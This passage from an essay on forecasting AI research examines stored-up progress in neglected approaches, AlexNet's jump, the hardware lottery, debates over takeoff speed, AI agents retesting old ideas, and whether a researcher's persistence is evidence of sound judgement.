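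A shortage of money can create an overhang even in a method that people test every year. If each test of a neglected method uses $10,000 of computing and each test of the dominant one uses $100 million, suddenly matching the larger budget would raise the neglected method's computing power 10,000-fold, which is about 27 years of growth at the rate above. Regular small tests therefore don't rule out an overhang. But if a method improves steadily from the smallest tests to the largest, that suggests there is one and makes a much bigger test worth paying for.

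### The five approaches

| Approach | Nearly complete? | Missing input growing anyway? | Untested as it grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Mostly, by about 1990 | Yes, graphics chips and pictures on the web | Only for short periods |
| Capsule networks | No, routing did not work as intended | Partly, but the chips suit other designs | No |
| Spiking networks | No, training large ones is still hard | No, the field pays for its own chips | No |
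| Evolutionary computation | Yes, as a helper to other methods | Yes, language models | Partly |
| Cyc | No, it never began to learn by itself | No, it needed skilled labour | No |

Neural networks came closest to meeting all three conditions, but the untested periods were short. Researchers were setting records with graphics chips within four years of Nvidia opening them to general-purpose computing.

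Evolution strategies are the clearest case of an untested method. Few researchers tried them on models with billions of weights until several years after such models appeared. They worked when Qiu's team tried them in 2025, but probably no better than reinforcement learning, so the gain stored up during the delay was modest.

Approaches with active communities are tested all the time. More than a hundred groups had joined Intel's programme for its Loihi chip by 2021, and researchers tried at least six other kinds of routing for capsules. If either approach could have produced a large gain on existing computers, one of these groups would probably have found part of it. The more active a field is, the less stored-up progress it is likely to have, although advocates sometimes describe their field as both thriving and about to release decades of it.

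### How far ahead AlexNet was

If neural networks had stored up a lot of progress, AlexNet should have been far ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, checked this in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* by estimating how many years of progress at the earlier rate AlexNet's result was worth. It got three answers, depending on the scale.

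The best error rates in the ImageNet contest were 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. AI Impacts used 16.4 per cent for 2012, the score of a version of AlexNet trained only on the contest's own pictures. Dividing the last year's progress by the previous year's, and subtracting the one year that had actually passed, gives the size of the jump:

| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Jump |
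|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | About 3 years |
| Number of times the error rate halved | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.0 | About 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.333 | 2.21 | 6.6 | About 6 years |

AI Impacts prefers the last two scales because cutting the error rate by one point gets harder when few errors are left. AlexNet does not reach ten years of progress on any of the three scales, which is the group's threshold for a substantial jump.

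The measurement is fragile because the contest had run only twice before, so the trend is based on a single year's progress. AI Impacts calls the trend's shape "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had got one more picture in a hundred wrong, the first figure in the last column would be over 6 years instead of 3.

The contest also recorded only who was winning, so neural networks could have improved for years without it showing in the results until they overtook the leading method. The jump of three to six years is therefore evidence of how much AlexNet surprised people who followed the contest, but only indirect evidence of how long neural networks had been held back.

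### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the same method to 38 trends, including the size of ships and the price of books. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 had one equal to at least a century. In 12 (32 per cent), a jump of a century or more stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32 per cent is a loose upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had no jump of even ten years.

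Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures of how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3. One plausible explanation is that engineers work on the main job continuously and so collect each gain when it becomes available, as yearly testing does in the model above. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the effect of effort on jumps among its unanswered questions.

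Grace also describes the ten clearest jumps. One of them, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, comes close to an overhang. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, similar to a record-breaking ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes then got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 one had the range, and it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. For military cargo, this jump equaled about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate.

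Engineers had been testing planes throughout, so only people who watched the Atlantic record alone would have missed the progress. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles, which had to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted a jump. A forecaster can likewise track a neglected approach's own results from year to year instead of waiting for it to beat the leader.

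The history of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, is better evidence for people who think experts can overlook something large. Researchers thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 a ceramic, a surprising kind of material for a superconductor, worked at about that temperature. The next year a related material passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. A mistaken belief about what was possible had probably discouraged people from looking.

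The parallel with AI is limited because physicists could quickly make and test new materials once they knew which family to try. A new way of building AI usually needs years of small improvements before anyone can tell how good it is, as Hinton's team expected of capsules.

Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in this rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. AlexNet fits this pattern because its own lead was modest and rapid progress followed.

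### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes the best argument that failed approaches include good ideas. If an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, a good idea can lose because it doesn't suit them.

Her main example is neural networks. By her account, backpropagation dates from 1963 and convolutional networks from the 1980s, yet the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks, largely because ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. These processors work through instructions more or less in order and fetch data from memory through a narrow channel, while a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications at once. Several groups built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many were designed for logic programs, and none had enough customers to survive. The popular programming languages in AI, LISP and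 Prolog, also suited logic better than networks.

Graphics chips solved the problem by accident. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker concludes that a good idea can fail because just one of the several things it needs is missing. She thinks the problem is getting worse, because chipmakers now design for the calculations that today's networks use. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea. One of her examples is capsule networks, which run badly on chips designed for today's networks.

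Bayes' rule shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that one approach in ten is good, and that bad approaches always fail. Suppose also that good approaches fail 30 per cent of the time on suitable hardware and 90 per cent of the time on unsuitable hardware. Before any test, the odds that an approach is good are 1 to 9. After it fails, they are:

| Hardware | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Odds that the approach is good | Probability |
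|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 0.3 | 1 to 30 | About 3% |
| Unsuitable | 0.9 | 1 to 10 | About 9% |

Hooker gives good reasons for moving some failed approaches from the top row to the bottom one. A critic who dismisses an idea because it failed on unsuitable hardware puts too much weight on weak evidence. But the probability stays below the original 10 per cent, because bad ideas also fail on unsuitable hardware. Identifying the good ones takes other evidence, such as strong results on problems small enough to run on any machine. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

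The hardware lottery also weakens the case for an overhang. If an approach runs badly on graphics chips, improvements in those chips help it little, so little progress is stored up. Defenders who blame the hardware for its past failures therefore can't also expect today's data centres to make it improve suddenly. Somebody would have to build new chips first, which is slow and easy to notice. The exception is an approach that researchers can rearrange to fit existing chips, as the EGGROLL team did with evolution strategies.

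### Would weaker versions come first?

AI safety researchers have long argued about a more extreme kind of overhang, in which an obscure approach becomes extremely powerful before society has time to react. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks this is likely. He expects a new approach that learns as the brain does to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field) within two years. He estimates that this transition will take roughly 30 person-years of research or less. He does not know when it will happen, but suggests 5 to 25 years.

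His argument has four steps:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. A fairly simple algorithm with human abilities must therefore exist.
2. Nobody has found it, and language models do not have it.
3. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until it had solved most of the problem. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. Reaching the level of a skilled player was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work.
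4. The new algorithm would need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. The world already has enormous numbers of such chips, as well as some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

On this account, chips and papers have accumulated, but a necessary idea is still missing. Nobody can test the method in the meantime because nobody has thought of it yet.

The best-known case for the other side is *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the world. He therefore forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, far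 above the usual 3 per cent or so, so people would have plenty of warning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In a debate transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions of a technology will come first but denied that their effects will be proportionate. He argued that a forerunner can have 95 per cent of the technology and much less than 10 per cent of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have never come close to building a spaceship, and no earlier cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. But Christiano argues in his essay that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. Engineers do aim at usefulness, so they are more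 likely to improve it step by step.

The AI Impacts study partly supports both sides. Measures of how well a product did its main job rarely jumped, as Christiano would expect. But the first atomic bombs released several thousand times as much energy for their weight as earlier explosives, and Grace notes that by the time physicists understood this was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. This is close to the missing idea Byrnes describes.

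Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, though his exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. But he argues that slow progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to remove, and he can't see what that would be once the core algorithm is known.

Earlier attempts to imitate the brain suggest some candidates. Spiking networks work on a small scale, but their training methods run into trouble on a larger one. Hierarchical temporal memory began with a theory of the cortex and has found little practical use. The brain is proof that a suitable algorithm exists, but that was equally true in 1969, so it is little evidence of how close anyone is to finding one. Some evidence also suggests that the core idea matters less than Byrnes supposes. Several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer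 without clearly surpassing it, which suggests that data and computing power limit them all. Byrnes could answer that these designs are too similar to one another to test his claim.

Neural networks followed Christiano's pattern. They were reading cheques 16 years before AlexNet and improving speech recognition three years before it. But most computer-vision researchers ignored these results, so weaker versions can appear without anyone heeding them as a warning.

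The two sides disagree mainly about whether a half-working version of the new approach would do anything valuable. Byrnes allows that early versions might earn money in robotics, so one successful product would not refute him. If the approach were widely used and improved steadily for several years, that would be strong evidence for Christiano's view.

### Retesting old ideas with AI

Overhangs depend on nobody testing a method, often because a fair test takes a skilled researcher months. If AI agents could rebuild an old idea, run it on modern hardware and tune it properly for a few thousand dollars, far fewer gains would go undiscovered.

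Agents can already do much of the engineering. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench, a test based on real software problems. He argues that AI has automated a major part of AI research. The company Prime Intellect ran 153 experiments in which 18 models worked alone, for up to eight days each, on training a small language model more efficiently. The company was not strongly convinced that the methods the models found would work on larger ones.

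A fair retest also requires judgment, because when an old idea fails again, the researcher has to decide whether the idea or the attempt was at fault. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, partly because the agents misjudged the standard for publication and were poor at abandoning a failing line of work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have succeeded mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

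False alarms are another problem. TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* reports on an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to have a weak model teach a stronger one. In five days, for $18,000, they beat a human team and nearly got a perfect score. But the experiment used small models, and when Anthropic tried the winning method on the full-sized Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was not statistically significant, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Claude AARs hit 0.97*.

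At that price, retesting fifty neglected approaches would cost $900,000, less than a hundredth of what Liu estimates it costs to train one large language model. Suppose that each approach has a 2 per cent chance of being good, and that a cheap test passes half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. On average, one of the fifty is good and 49 are bad, so the expected number of passes is:

- good approaches: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
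- bad approaches: 49 × 0.1 = 4.9

An approach that passes has a 9 per cent chance of being good (0.5 ÷ 5.4). That is still low, but it is more than four times the starting figure, and the test narrows fifty candidates to about five that deserve a larger one. Small retests would therefore help researchers decide where to look among the failures, a question the hardware lottery leaves open.

Searches of this kind suit AI well. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had been very good at "systematically exploring this long tail" of open problems and solving the easiest ones. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that his automated research program made real improvements, but no groundbreaking ones. Clark, who is more optimistic about automation, wrote in Import AI that there is still little evidence of AI producing "big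 paradigm-shifting insights".

Retesting only works on ideas that someone has already written down, which excludes the algorithm Byrnes expects. He predicted that language models would be no more than helpful tools in finding it, like software libraries and search engines. AI may come to do more than that, but agents have so far done best where answers are easy to verify, and the only way to check a new theory of intelligence is to build the system and see what it can do.

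## What a story of persistence is evidence of

Someone may have to work on a new approach to AI for decades before there is much evidence that it works. In a story of persistence, a researcher does this and turns out to be right. People who hear such a story tend to conclude that the researcher has unusually good judgement, which is partly true of Geoffrey Hinton. They also tend to conclude that other stubborn researchers deserve more belief, but there is little support for this.

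### Hinton's advice

In a 2017 interview, Hinton advised new researchers to look for something that everybody seems to be doing wrong, and to keep at it when people tell them it is no good. He reasoned that researchers with good intuitions will eventually succeed by following them, and that if your intuitions are bad, "it doesn't matter what you do".

This leaves out the cost of the work the researcher gives up. Someone with bad intuitions can still do useful work on other people's ideas. Suppose the results have these values:

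| | Intuition is good | Intuition is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the intuition | 100 | 0 |
| Join an established project | 10 | 10 |

Hinton's argument works only if the bottom right figure is 0. If it is 10, following an intuition with a chance *p* of being good is worth 100 × *p* on average, and the established project is worth 10, so the intuition is worth following only if *p* is above 10 per cent.

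The same interview contains an example of this downside. Andrew Ng, the interviewer, recalled that his first project at Google Brain had involved a lot of work on learning without labels because of Hinton's influence. Hinton replied, "I may have misled you". He still thought such learning would be crucial in the long run, but learning from labelled examples had worked far better over the previous ten years.

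Hinton also said that if you think an idea is really good and other people call it complete nonsense, "then you know you're really onto something". This is a stronger version of the comeback argument because it treats dismissal as a good sign. His evidence was a method for approximating difficult probability calculations, which two experts had thought was the work of someone drunk or stupid. The method proved useful, but one success cannot show how often experts are right when they react that way.

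His later advice was better because it included a condition for stopping and a warning that success is unlikely. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he told young researchers not to give up on an unpopular idea "until you've figured out why it's wrong". He added that most such ideas are wrong and that one is right only very occasionally.

In the Nobel interview Hinton compared neural networks with continental drift, which nearly all geologists rejected for decades. Alfred Wegener, a climatologist, had pointed to matching soils and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, coal in the Arctic and glacier scratches on tropical rocks. Hinton thought the brain was similar evidence for neural networks, since it shows that a network can learn complicated things. But unlike the matching fossils, which supported one particular theory, the brain equally supports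 spiking networks, capsule networks and hierarchical temporal memory, none of which has had comparable success.

Hinton traced his confidence partly to childhood. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he decided that everyone around him was wrong, and at about nine he heard a radio programme on continental drift. These experiences probably helped him persist, but they came long before he knew anything about neural networks, so the same willingness to defy a consensus would have led him to defend a bad idea too.

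### Correct predictions from poor forecasters

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting a huge success can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains the idea behind the model. Extreme outcomes are so rare that people who consider all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a promising sign predict them often, so they are more likely to get one right.

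An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the values of 10,000 ideas follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an idea is a big success if its value is above 2. About 228 ideas are big successes. Forecasters see only a first impression of each idea, which is its value plus a random error that varies as much as the values do. Half the variation in first impressions is noise, so the best forecast is half the first impression. A careful forecaster halves each impression, while an overreacting one takes it at face value. Given a first impression of 3, the careful forecaster predicts a value of 1.5, which is below the threshold for a big success, and the overreacting one predicts 3, which is above it.

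| Forecaster | Big successes predicted | Correct | Share correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 61% | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 786 | 145 | 18% | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster finds ten times as many big successes, despite being much less accurate. A correct prediction picked at random from the two records would have a 91 per cent chance of being the overreacting forecaster's.

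A correct bold prediction is still better evidence that a forecaster is careful than a bold prediction whose outcome is unknown, because the overreacting forecaster made 97 per cent of all the bold predictions but only 91 per cent of the correct ones. AlexNet should therefore raise our opinion of Hinton compared with other people who made bold claims, but it doesn't show that he is a better forecaster than someone who seldom makes them.

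Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the laboratory experiments had similar results. People who made wild bets that paid off were remembered for their successes but were, on average, the worst predictors.

The professional forecasts came from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, who predicted interest rates and inflation. Daily Speculations, a blog by market traders, gives the period as mid-2002 to mid-2005. A forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. The analyst with six correct extreme forecasts, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others.

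Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most economists did not. He credited a visit to a Californian clothing maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The critic at Daily Speculations reasonably objected that three years is a short period and that the measure partly guarantees the result. An economist who stays near the average can't score an extreme success, so the measure selects people who often stray from the average, and they will usually have larger errors. Denrell and Fang could answer that this is why extreme successes are a bad way to choose a forecaster. The data support that practical lesson better than they support Denrell's stronger claim that successful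 bold predictions provide no information about competence.

Public attention makes the problem worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that people often judge forecasts only after an extreme event, which rewards forecasters for always predicting calamity. Similarly, if journalists wait until a breakthrough arrives to look for people who foresaw it, someone who constantly predicts breakthroughs will always look prescient.

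Denrell also defends some of the people who were wrong. Those who expected the Beatles to fail probably judged the evidence sensibly, and anyone who had predicted that the band would outsell everyone would have been right without good grounds. A similar defence applies to the critics who wrote off the perceptrons of the 1960s.

### Scientists can help their predictions come true

A researcher who believes in an approach can help it succeed, whereas an economist's forecast has almost no effect on inflation. Hinton made backpropagation widely known, introduced pretraining and taught the students who built AlexNet. Some of his success therefore reflects research skill, even if he was no better than others at forecasting.

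Denrell also distinguishes between tasks that require skill and tasks in which luck can be enough. An unskilled runner will not win an Olympic sprint, but an unskilled trader can have an excellent year. Research is somewhere in between. Training a record-breaking network takes ability, but researchers can't control whether video game sales will pay for the development of the right chips.

Persistence helps most when an approach lacks something a stubborn person can supply, such as a better training method, and much less when the obstacle is computing power or a flaw in the central idea. Douglas Lenat worked on Cyc for nearly forty years, but it never began to learn by itself. Neural networks might have succeeded without any one champion, since a group in Lugano was setting records with graphics processors two years before AlexNet.

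To treat persistence as evidence, a forecaster needs its likelihood ratio. Suppose an approach has a 2 per cent chance of success, and champions stay with 90 per cent of the approaches that will succeed and 60 per cent of those that will fail.

| What the champion does | Likelihood ratio | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays for twenty years | 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 49 | About 3% |
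| Gives up | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 | 0.25 to 49 | About 0.5% |

With these invented figures, a champion's giving up changes the estimate by a factor of four, while staying barely changes it. The same is probably true of most champions, since people who have spent years on an idea have many reasons to continue. If a champion would never give up, staying provides no evidence. Hinton's move away from routing by agreement within about two years was therefore more informative than his earlier enthusiasm for it.

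### When overcoming adversity is impressive

Success after failure can be very strong evidence of quality. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) worked out when this is true, using a model in which early success brings resources and early failure takes them away.

In their main example, half of the people or firms are of high quality and half of low quality. High-quality ones succeed at the first attempt 60 per cent of the time, and low-quality ones 40 per cent. After a success, the chances rise to 70 and 59.5 per cent. After a failure, high-quality ones succeed half the time, and the model tries three different chances for low-quality ones:

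| Chance that a low-quality one succeeds after failing | Chance of high quality after failing, then succeeding | Chance of high quality after failing twice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 32% |
| 20% | 63% | 29% |
| 5% | 87% | 26% |

A high-quality firm fails and then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and a low-quality firm does so with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. High-quality firms therefore make up 0.2 ÷ 0.23, or 87 per cent, of the firms that fail and then succeed. For firms with two successes in a row, the share would be only 64 per cent, because early success makes the next one easy for almost any firm.

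Success after adversity can also be weak evidence of quality. In another version of the model, failure reduces both groups' chances of later success to similar levels, 15 and 10 per cent. Success then depends heavily on luck, and the chance of high quality after a success is only 39 per cent.

Denrell and colleagues found patterns like the first kind in two sets of data. Among Canadian hockey players who reached the top professional league, those the junior league had initially passed over scored more points and earned higher salaries than those it had selected. In an experiment on music downloads, among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were better than those that started out popular. The experiment is the stronger evidence, because early rejection could have made the hockey players work harder but could not have changed the songs.

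This supports the view that neural networks were a very good idea, because a bad approach would rarely lose its funding and reputation and then beat every rival in computer vision. Advocates of other neglected approaches can't draw the same conclusion about theirs, which have failed without later succeeding (the last column of the table). The harder it is for a bad approach to recover, the more strongly a comeback suggests that an approach is good, and the more strongly another failure suggests that it is bad.

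### How success stories change bets

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment to test whether people discount a story once they know that someone chose it to make a point. They recruited 1,650 people and analysed the responses of the 1,317 who passed all the comprehension checks.

Participants bet on which of two unnamed founders was more likely to have started a "unicorn", a company worth more than a billion dollars. One founder had graduated from college and the other had dropped out. A correct bet earned a one-dollar bonus. Before betting, one group saw five successful founders who had graduated, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both lists used the same companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), because each had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders.

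The people in the analysis had all acknowledged that the examples were selected to fit. They had also confirmed that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. Their bets still followed the examples:

| Examples shown | Share betting on the graduate |
|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% |
| None | 47% |
| Five dropouts | 32% |

The two groups that saw examples differed by 55 percentage points. In the group that saw graduates, 85 per cent said they were at least fairly confident, as did 78 per cent of the group that saw dropouts. Many participants invented reasons for their choice, although the researchers had given them none.

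Participants had little other information, and the experiment gave them no reason to think that following the examples would cost them money. The examples would probably influence an expert who knows many other cases less. The dropout examples, which are closer to the story of an outsider who proves everyone wrong, also shifted bets by only 15 points compared with the group that saw no examples. But the experiment used short lists with explicit warnings. A well-told account of Hinton's career is more detailed and comes without a warning, so it could have a larger effect.

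Lifchits and colleagues also point out that storytellers choose which feature of a success to emphasise, as well as which successes to describe. In their illustration, four of the five chosen successes share a feature that only six of all 17 successes have. Persistence may be a feature of this kind. The transformer, for example, was never out of favour, so people don't cite its inventors' story as a lesson in persistence.

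### Why a field needs stubborn people

Persistence has a better defence as a policy for a whole field. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a scientific community can do better when a few members pursue a less likely theory than when everyone works on the one the evidence favours.

Kitcher supposes that two methods might solve a problem and, to keep the algebra simple, that at most one of them will. Each method's chance rises with the number of people working on it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

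chance with *n* researchers = *p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the method's chance with unlimited researchers, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

With 100 researchers, *k* = 0.05, and methods with prospects of 60 and 10 per cent, the formula gives (5 + 1.79) ÷ 0.1, or about 68 people on the better method and 32 on the worse one. This split has a 66.0 per cent chance of solving the problem, compared with 59.6 per cent if everyone works on the better method, where the last 32 people would add very little.

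The gain depends on the neglected method having reasonable prospects. If its prospects are 1 per cent instead of 10, the formula still assigns it nine people, but those nine people raise the field's chance of success by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Ambition can produce some of this variety without stubbornness. Kitcher imagines that everyone wants to win a prize and that all users of the successful method are equally likely to win it. A less crowded method can then be attractive even if it is less likely to work. In the example, however, each of 100 researchers on the better method has a 0.60 per cent chance of the prize, and the first to leave would have only 0.49 per cent. Nobody leaves, though the field would benefit if 32 people did. Kitcher lists perseverance and personal investment among the traits that can help close such a gap between what individuals choose and what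 would benefit the field.

He also distinguishes between believing a theory and pursuing it. A researcher can think the dominant approach is probably right and still work on an alternative because others are neglecting it. This makes persistence even weaker evidence, since it may not even reflect the researcher's own confidence in the approach.

Kitcher gives the example of the geologist Alexander du Toit, who defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Du Toit turned out to be right. Kitcher also discusses Joseph Priestley, who wrongly defended phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it. Kitcher thinks both men did their fields a service, but their contemporaries could not have judged from persistence alone whether either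 man was right.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how a field can suffer when too few people keep pursuing an unpopular idea. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, apparently because it used a stain that showed them poorly. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren observed the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they were the main cause. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, had begun treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

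The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem in 2010 with scientists who choose between two slot machines. Each plays the one that looks better so far and learns from some of the others' results. If everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the better machine, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. The group can avoid this if its members see fewer of one another's results or some start with extreme beliefs. But both together "make the diversity too stable", Zollman warns in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, and the scientists then never agree, even when the evidence is good enough. A field therefore needs people who persist long enough to test an idea properly but eventually stop.

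Such models give little guidance on how many stubborn people a real field needs. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that mavericks stimulate their more conventional colleagues, so a mix of the two works best in many areas. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* argued that this conclusion resulted from errors and that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy. Muldoon and Weisberg also criticised earlier models in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, where they found that relaxing the simplifying assumptions could sometimes reverse the results. The models give good reason to keep some variety, but they can't justify a particular budget for capsule networks or Cyc.

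### Funders and forecasters

A funder and a forecaster can agree on every fact about an approach and still treat it differently. Suppose an approach has a 2 per cent chance of returning a hundred times the money invested and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is two dollars for each dollar invested (0.02 × 100), so a funder who can afford many such bets should make them. A forecaster should still expect any one of them to fail, because its chance of failure is 98 per cent.

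The size of the possible return determines how likely success has to be:

| Return if the approach succeeds | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 times the investment | 50% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

A large investment is weaker evidence of an approach's prospects than it seems. An investor hoping for a hundredfold return may put a large sum into a company while expecting to lose all of it. It would be a serious mistake to conclude that the investor thought success was likely, and so raise an estimate of the company's chances from 2 per cent to 50. If 2 per cent of such bets succeed, a forecast of 50 per cent for each has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.02 for a forecast of 2 per cent.

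Individual researchers can't spread a career over fifty approaches, so persisting with an unlikely one may be good for the field but bad for them. This is a reason for funding agencies to support people who work on unlikely ideas, and for everyone else to be careful about recommending such work to students based on Hinton's career.

### Two current bets

François Chollet's view of Ndea, his program-synthesis lab, fits the funder's reasoning. He called the chance of a breakthrough "small but real", which is a good reason to try but doesn't give outsiders a reason to expect success. The team makes a much stronger claim when it compares program synthesis with deep learning in 2012. By then neural networks were already used in working products and were improving with size, so a forecaster should look for similar results from program synthesis before accepting the comparison.

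Yann LeCun's start-up is a more complicated case, because he has already been right once against the prevailing opinion. He left Meta to build systems that learn to predict how the world around them will change, which he considers a better route to intelligence than large language models. This bet combines two predictions:

1. His own approach will work.
2. Large language models will reach a limit that prevents them from getting there first.

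LeCun's record is most relevant to the first prediction. Convolutional networks succeeded partly because he developed them, so he has shown that he can turn an unpopular idea into a working system. The second prediction is mostly about other people's work, so his position there is closer to that of the economists in Denrell and Fang's data. To judge him on it, a forecaster would need all his past predictions about rival methods, including the wrong ones, not just a headline about forty years of being right.

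As of December 2026, the leading general-purpose systems are still built on language models, and they have continued to improve since LeCun broke with the field over that approach. This counts against any prediction that language models would soon reach a limit. It is weaker evidence about whether his own approach will eventually work, since his company is young and a useful system might first appear in robotics. The start-up may well be worth funding, but once a forecaster has examined the system itself, LeCun's reputation should add little to the estimate of its chances.

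### Evidence that should count for more

Several kinds of evidence should move a forecaster more than a champion's persistence:

- **Tests by people with nothing to gain.** Independent tests of capsules revealed weaknesses that Hinton's confidence could not.
- **Adoption by people who already have something that works.** Google's switch to neural networks for speech recognition is an example.
- **Gains from size and a missing ingredient that is getting cheaper.** Both were visible before AlexNet, and a forecaster can check them without relying on anyone's confidence.
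- **A deadline the champion keeps to.** Lenat's dates for when Cyc would learn by itself kept moving. A champion who says in advance what result would show the idea to be wrong, and gives up when that result arrives, is a much better source of evidence.
- **A complete record of predictions.** Rodney Brooks publishes his failures along with his successes, so readers can see how often he is wrong.
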